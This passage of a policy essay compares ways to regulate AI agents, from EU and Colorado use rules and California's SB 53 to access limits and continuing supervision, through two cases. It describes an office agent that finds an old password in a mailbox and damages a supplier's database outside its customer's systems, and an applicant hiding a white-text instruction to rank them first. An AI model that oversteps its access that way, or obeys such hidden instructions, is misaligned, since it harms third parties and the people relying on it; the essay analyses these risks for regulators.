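A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the few firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They say less about dangerous models from smaller companies, and admit they have no very good answer. Their proposal also deliberately leaves out ordinary systems for tasks such as processing insurance claims.

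California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts part of this idea into practice. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has heavier duties:

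- It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

SB 53 does not cover a company with no model above 10²⁶ training operations, however large its revenue, so Gardhouse and colleagues are only partly right to describe the law as moving the trigger from the technology to the developer. Even a covered company does not have to produce a release report for a model below that threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

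New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that both laws may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later and that it might then need to legislate further.

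The advocacy group ARI objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. The claim about the law is too broad if it includes Europe, where developers of the most advanced models must reduce systemic risks. But it is a fair description of SB 53, which lets a developer lower its standards by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

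SB 53 would help neither the applicants nor the supplier. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The supplier's loss is $40,000. A developer-based law could set lower harm thresholds, but it would still not apply to the office agent's vendor if the vendor is a small company that licenses its model from another developer.

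### Rules based on actions and access

A law could also attach duties to what an agent may do, such as spend money, change records or contact people. Nannini and colleagues recommend an inventory of an agent's external actions, which would be a starting point, although they intend it to help providers find out which existing laws apply, not to create a new legal category. For example, if an agent can repair an energy company's control systems, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive applies, including its requirement to report incidents within 24 hours.

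Their inventory could also guide an agent while it runs. They suggest sorting actions into four levels, which for the recruiter might be human resources, recruitment, rejecting a candidate, and sending one particular rejection. The risks and responsible people recorded at the higher levels would also apply to each action below them. Software would combine these records with current information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. For example, the agent could send a routine acknowledgement automatically but wait for approval before sending a rejection.

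Nannini and colleagues also report a simpler test from Spain's data protection authority, the "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act autonomously in ways that affect individuals. The recruiter's agent plausibly does all three, because it reads letters from strangers, handles their personal data and sends rejections. An applicant could hide the instruction "rank this candidate first" in a letter by using white text. The rule covers the agent without anyone having to decide whether its intended purpose includes hiring.

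Access is much easier to observe than purpose. When the recruiter connects the mailbox, the vendor's software can detect that the agent can now read and send messages. The vendor can also enforce limits in ordinary software outside the language model, so that the model cannot override them even if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. The vendor would naturally be responsible for building these controls, and the customer for deciding which permissions to grant.

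The main weakness is that permissions reveal little about fairness. If the agent only displays a ranking and the recruiter sends the rejections by hand, the agent needs permission only to read the letters, but its ranking can be just as biased. Some permissions are also too broad to be informative. An agent with a web browser can order stationery, apply for a loan or sign in to a supplier's database. A limit on each transaction can also be misleading, because an agent that may spend up to $500 at a time can spend $500,000 in a thousand transactions.

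An access rule would be most useful to the supplier. It could require the agent to use only the accounts its customer assigned to it, and to ask before changing anything outside the customer's systems. Either restriction, if properly enforced, would have prevented the loss.

### Continuing supervision

Because an agent's risks can change after release, Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look beyond discrete models and systems, monitor how agents behave in practice, and rely less on reports filed before sale. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already submit. They note that companies that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the EU AI Act, so its rules barely apply to them.

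Coglianese and Crum reach a similar conclusion by considering tools with many functions. A detailed rule that suits one function will not suit the next, and a standard for results is hard to enforce when a product can produce so many kinds of result. They favour management-based regulation, in which companies must identify and manage their own risks while regulators stay vigilant and adapt. The office agent's vendor and the recruiter's firm would each have to look for harmful uses, both before and after release, and act on what they found.

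This is more a way of regulating than a trigger for regulation, so a legislature would still have to decide which companies it covers. It also relies heavily on the regulator's ability to recognise a bad plan, since a company can write risk assessments and change nothing. Staff with that ability are expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

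A self-regulatory body might be able to pay more. An article in Lawfare outlines one that all frontier developers would have to obey. A government agency would supervise the body and hear appeals, which could then go to federal court. The article argues that careful design can address the two usual criticisms, that industry will capture the body and that its rules will be stifling. Even a well-designed body would not supervise the recruiter's firm.

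Supervisors also need to be told about incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI systems better than frontier models, and can exclude incidents that cause no physical damage. The Commission tries to fix this in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording covers the theft of a model more clearly than damage to a supplier's database.

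### The two cases compared

| Approach | What triggers duties | Who bears them | Agent that rejects applicants | Agent that damages the supplier's database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, as in the EU | A listed intended purpose | Provider and deployer | Covered unless the vendor has consistently excluded hiring | Not covered |
| Use, as in Colorado | Material influence on a decision about a person | Mainly the employer | Covered | Not covered |
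| Capability | Test results, or computation as a stand-in | Model developer | Not covered, unless the test includes ordinary skills | Covered only if the model happens to have a tested dangerous ability |
| Developer, as in SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; revenue for the heavier duties | Frontier developer | Not covered | Loss far too small |
| Action and access | Permission to contact people, change records or use outside accounts | Vendor and customer | Sending rejections covered, ranking alone not | Covered |
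| Continuing supervision | Depends on which companies the law names | Vendor and customer, if named | Covered if their reviews find the use | Covered, though perhaps only after an incident |

Only continuing supervision could fully cover both cases, and it would do so by leaving the hardest judgments to companies and regulators. Access rules fit the supplier best, and Colorado's approach fits the applicants best.

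### Combining the approaches

These approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules about use may be necessary, and Wang and colleagues accept some rules about technology. A sensible combination would make each company responsible mainly for things it can see and change. Large developers would have to look for dangerous abilities and widespread bias, vendors would have to limit what their agents can do, and employers would have to tell applicants about automated decisions.

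Wang and colleagues would also have regulators look beyond AI companies and identify the practical barriers at each step between an intention and the harm. Regulators would then check which existing rules rely on those barriers and whether AI weakens any of the barriers. Their example is biological weapons, where an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory even if a model supplies the knowledge. In the supplier's case, one barrier was that few people would bother to search a customer's mailbox for an old password. An agent can do that in seconds, so expiring passwords and regular backups now matter more.

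Combining rules costs more, however, and companies already face several overlapping ones. A break-in that met each law's definition could require reports within 24 hours under NIS2, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Laws can reduce this duplication. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. In Europe, according to Nannini and colleagues, a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's.

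The amount of work also depends on who does it. If 1,000 customers each spend two days documenting the same agent, they spend 2,000 working days in total, mostly duplicating each other's work. The vendor could describe the agent's actions and build the controls once, so that each customer records only what it uses the agent for and which permissions it has granted.

Access rules could also make use-based rules work better. Under Colorado's approach, a firm may not notice when a covered use begins. A law could require the vendor's software to ask anyone who connects a mailbox whether the agent will help make decisions about people, and to alert the firm's compliance staff if the answer is yes. A recruiter in a hurry might click "no", but the firm could later check that answer against the 180 rejections in the agent's log.
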